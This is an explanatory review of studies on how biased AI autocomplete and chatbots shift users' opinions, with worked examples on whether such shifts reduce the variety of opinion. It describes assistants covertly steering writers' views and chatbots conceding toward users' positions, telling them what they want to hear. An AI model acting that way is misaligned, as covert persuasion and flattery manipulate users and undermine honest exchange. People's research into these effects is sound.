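People can submit a text without believing it, so researchers have to ask them afterwards to find out whether AI changed their minds. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) did this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* with 1,506 Americans who wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad.

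Writers whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those without an assistant to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In the later survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The assistants moved stated opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations in opposite directions.

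People wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggested text, and took 11.5% whole from the assistant's suggestions. Only 30% of those who probably disagreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who probably agreed with it.

In March 2026, Science Advances published two further experiments with 2,582 people by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several researchers from the earlier study. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education, and some saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. Afterwards, the people who saw these suggestions were nearly half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position the suggestions favoured than people who had written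 alone.

A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. The list shifted attitudes less than the suggestions did, so the arguments can explain only part of the shift. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, but their attitudes still shifted.

The second experiment had a stronger design, because the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Participants who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's position, while those without suggestions did not. Warning participants about the bias, either before they wrote or immediately afterwards,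 did not reduce the shift.

In both studies, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant, so the results show that an assistant can change people's opinions, but not how much an ordinary one does. In early tests by Jakesch and colleagues, when a writer argued strongly against the assistant's assigned view, GPT-3 began to continue the writer's argument. To keep the suggestions biased, the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without such instructions, an assistant might mostly follow the writer's opinion.

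In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions with an AI assistant. They also analysed the records of 1,291 sessions, again with a deliberately biased assistant. Writers often read a suggestion before they had finished thinking of their own point, then decided whether they agreed with it, and built on it. People were much more likely to write about a topic if they had seen suggestions on it, even after the researchers allowed for text accepted directly from the AI. Suggestions could therefore make people's reasons more alike even if their conclusions still differ.

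AI-assisted writing can also influence people who only read it. In another experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 7,996 people rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further towards the position argued than human-written ones did. But these paragraphs argued for many different positions, so more persuasive writing need not move readers towards the same opinion.

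### A shift is not always a narrowing

Whether a change in beliefs reduces variety depends on who moves and how far. If everyone moves by the same amount *c*, then

new opinion = old opinion + *c*

and the standard deviation stays the same. If everyone instead moves a fraction *k* of the way towards the same point *T*, then

new opinion = (1 − *k*) × old opinion + *k* × *T*

and the standard deviation is multiplied by 1 − *k*. When everyone moves 20% of the way, it falls by 20%, wherever the point is.

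The table applies this to five people who rate a policy from 0 to 100. In the last row, the two who dislike the policy use an assistant that argues against it, the two who like it use one that argues for it, and the person in the middle uses neither.

| | Opinions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using AI | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 28.3 |
| Everyone moves up by 10 points | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 28.3 |
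| Everyone moves 20% of the way to 100 | 28, 44, 60, 76, 92 | 60 | 22.6 |
| Opponents move 20% of the way to 0, supporters 20% of the way to 100 | 8, 24, 50, 76, 92 | 50 | 31.2 |

The two middle cases have the same average, so an experiment that reports only averages can't distinguish them. In the last case, the average stays at 50 although four of the five people have changed their opinion, and they disagree more than before.

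The figures from Jakesch and colleagues give a rough idea of how large such an effect might be. If everyone used the favourable assistant, the average opinion would rise by 0.22 standard deviations, but the variety of opinions could still rise, fall or stay the same. If half the population used each assistant, the averages of the two halves would differ by 0.41 standard deviations. If opinions within each half stayed as varied as before, the overall standard deviation would then rise by about 2%.

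According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a biased model used by large numbers of people could sway a whole population's position on a policy. That could decide a close vote without making people's opinions more alike.

### Whether opinions have become less varied

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured the spread of opinions among 4,088 Americans who each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed one of 12 policy topics, such as taxes, energy or rules for chatbots, for about ten minutes on average. The others talked about travel. Everyone rated a set of proposals on their assigned topic from 0 to 10, before and after the conversation.

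The researchers compared the changes with those in four earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts who disagree with one another. The organizers measure participants' opinions before and after. The table shows how much opinions moved apart (positive numbers) or together (negative numbers).

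| | After talking to a chatbot | After a deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of opinions | +0.10 to +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | +0.03 | −0.31 |

This is evidence against the idea that a short conversation with a chatbot makes people's opinions more alike, and weaker evidence that it makes them more different. The increase in the standard deviation from before the conversation to after it was statistically significant, but it was not significantly larger than the change among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07). The change in the partisan gap could easily be due to chance. A deliberative poll involves much more than a ten-minute conversation, so a longer or more structured discussion with a chatbot might have a different effect.

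The six models had similar effects on people's opinions, with no significant differences overall. If models tend to push people the same way, using several of them would do little to keep opinions varied. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have missed differences on particular topics.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may have failed to reduce disagreement because they tell people what they want to hear more than human opponents do. They did not test this, but an earlier experiment gives it some support. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial topics. Some read a fixed statement written by a model, and others debated with a chatbot that took a position. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. When the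 chatbot had personal information about the user, both sides moved more.

In these debates, the person and the chatbot came to agree more, but this does not make different people's opinions more alike. A chatbot could move towards a supporter's view of a policy in one conversation and towards an opponent's in the next. Both people would keep their opinions, perhaps with more certainty. They would lose a source of disagreement, but the variety of opinions in the population would stay the same or grow.

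People's opinions also depend on what they hear from one another. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, with language models playing both the people and the AI adviser they consulted. An adviser instructed to be neutral changed the average rating by 0.12 points on a five-point scale in groups of similar people, but only 0.07 points in mixed groups. Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people reinforce one another's views and that a neutral adviser interrupts this.

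They present this as a hypothesis for later research, and it is not evidence about real groups. Their main results are changes in average ratings, which don't show whether opinions became less varied, even within the simulation. The simulated people may also agree too readily. Yao found that models' opinions converged in group discussions, and Dong and Yakura found that simulated writers were less varied than the real people they were imitating.

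### Lost variety or informed agreement

If later studies find that opinions have converged, this could mean that people have lost views and arguments that would be useful to others, or that they have learned relevant facts and come to agree for good reasons. The narrower partisan gap after deliberative polls is usually interpreted in the second way, because participants have heard opposing views and often know more at the end.

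For this reason, Hewitt and colleagues treat deliberative polls as a standard for good influence. They found that average opinions tended to move in the same direction after conversations with chatbots as after the polls. This supports the idea that chatbots can inform people, but it doesn't show whether people's opinions became more alike. They also point out that similar changes can have different causes.

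To test whether people agree because they are better informed or because they followed their assistant, researchers could randomly assign them to accurate assistants that lean different ways, then let everyone hear the other side's best case. The groups should end up close together if people had become better informed, but would stay apart if they had only followed their assistant. In the social media experiment, the two assistants moved opinions in opposite directions. Better information alone is unlikely to explain this, although the researchers did not then show people the other side's case.

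Researchers can check accuracy for questions with a known answer, and for forecasts once the outcome is known. Informed agreement should bring the average of people's answers closer to the truth, not just the individual answers, because averaging doesn't cancel out errors that people share.

Questions of value have no such check, so people's reasons matter more. Researchers could ask people to explain their opinion and state the best argument against it. People who have thought an issue through should be able to do both, and they may well reach the same conclusion for different reasons. If most people instead gave the same few arguments that appear in the model's output and overlooked the same objections that it omits, that would suggest their reasoning had become less varied.

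Who changes their mind also matters. A two-point gap between two groups can shrink to one point because each group moves half a point, or because one group moves a full point. One-sided movement is not always a bad sign, since one group may have been less well informed. But if smaller groups moved towards the most common view in models' answers on many topics, regardless of the evidence, this would be hard to explain as learning.

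All of these tests require people to answer without AI help, or researchers could mistake similar texts for similar beliefs.
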